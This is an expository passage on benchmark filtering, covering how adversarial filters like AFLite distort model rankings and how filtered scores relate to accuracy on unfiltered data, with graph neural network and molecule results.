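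Exact labels remove the objection. A program computes the label of every graph, so unless the program has a bug or computes the wrong property, every candidate is labeled correctly, including the graphs that mislead the baseline.

The results suggest it did neither. The graphlet kernel, which can detect triangles directly, scored 99.6%, and Tolmachev and colleagues attribute its few errors to random sampling of subgraphs. If 5% of the labels had been wrong at random, a method that finds triangles would have scored about 95%. The kernel scored only 60.3% on clique distance, because small subgraphs contain little information about how far apart two cliques are.

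### Fairness to the model that does the filtering

A filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 90% of items right and their errors are unrelated. If the filter kept only the items the first model got wrong, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

Phang and colleagues tested for this effect with AFLite, the filter that repeatedly deletes predictable items. They used 18 language models in turn to provide its embeddings and applied it to four datasets: MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense. They changed AFLite to train its classifiers only on training data and then filter the validation set with them. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the validation items.

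Stronger filters generally made the items harder for the models. On the full MNLI validation set, the 18 models scored between 60.2% and 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about one-third. The weakest models sometimes did slightly better as the filter got stronger, possibly because it removed items that had misled them.

The models' rankings changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left all the models' scores within about ten points of each other, so a few items could change a model's rank. On the two common-sense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the filter. Some of this instability is expected when most of the remaining items are too hard for any of the models.

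Filtering put the model used as the filter at a particular disadvantage. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own embeddings had selected the items, and none rose. The weakest was already at the bottom and could not fall. The evaluated models shared pretraining with the ones in the filter but were otherwise trained separately, so the shared pretraining was enough to cause the effect. Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it.

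They recommend evaluating many different models and not using the filter's own model to measure how hard a dataset is. They also suggest combining several models in the filter, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly among models. This would take more computation, and the filter would still tend to keep items on which people disagree.

The 2021 filter should cause less of this problem. It is a logistic regression on a short list of counts, and none of the networks tested on the filtered benchmark shares its weights or pretraining. Its errors have a known source, so a designer can predict which models it will affect, whereas a language model's errors may depend on pretraining details that nobody can list.

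Some unfairness can remain because a model can make the same errors as the filter without sharing its weights. A GCN with degree inputs relies on much of the same information as the baseline. On a test set of graphs the baseline missed, it would be at a disadvantage compared with the graphlet kernel, which counts triangles directly. This is intended if the GCN uses degrees as a substitute for finding triangles, but the filter would also penalize a network that sensibly combines degrees with partial evidence about shape. If the training set came from the same filter and contained a reversed correlation, the GCN could gain an advantage by learning the opposite rule. Without a re-audit, nobody can tell whether the 2021 comparison favors the GCN or puts it at a disadvantage.

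### Filtered scores and accuracy on the original data

A filtered score does not estimate how well a model would do on the generator's ordinary output, because filtering changes the mix of items. If the baseline gets a share p of the candidates right, a model's accuracy on all of them is

accuracy on all candidates = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here a is the model's accuracy on the candidates that the baseline gets right, and b is its accuracy on the others. The table compares two invented models for p = 0.87. The first gets 95% of the baseline's successes right but 60% of its failures, while the second gets 90% of both.

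| | All candidates | Equal numbers of successes and failures | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90.5% | 77.5% | 60% |
| Second model | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |

The first model is slightly better on the original data and much worse on both filtered sets. Both results are correct. The original data show how often a model is right on the generator's usual output, while the filtered data show how much it depends on the kind of clue the baseline uses.

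Readers could calculate both if designers reported p, a and b, but only for a model that did not train on the filtered set. The 2021 networks did train on it. If they had trained on unfiltered candidates instead, they would have learned different weights, so readers cannot work out from the published scores what their accuracy on those candidates would have been.

The original distribution also reflects the generator's settings, so it is not a natural standard either. The 2021 triangle graphs contain at most one triangle and come from two simple procedures. A perfect score on them is good evidence of performance on similar graphs, but not on networks with thousands of nodes or many overlapping triangles.

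Tolmachev and colleagues also tested their models on two collections of real molecules, NCI1 and MUTAG. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of "yes" items found. For GCN, GIN and GAT, the triangle column repeats the scores with identical nodes.

| Model | Triangles (accuracy) | NCI1 (F1) | MUTAG (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.0% | 79.0% | 87.5% |
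| GIN | 74.1% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| GAT | 50.0% | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 75.9% | 86.5% |
| Transformer with adjacency mask | 100.0% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

The plain transformer had a perfect score on triangles but the lowest score of the five on both sets of molecules. The masked transformer beat GIN by 26 points on triangles but by only 1.6 on NCI1, and it did slightly worse than GIN on MUTAG, which has just 188 molecules. Molecules come with information about their atoms, and their classification may not depend on triangles at all. A clear difference in how well two networks find triangles can therefore be a poor guide to which one a chemist should use.
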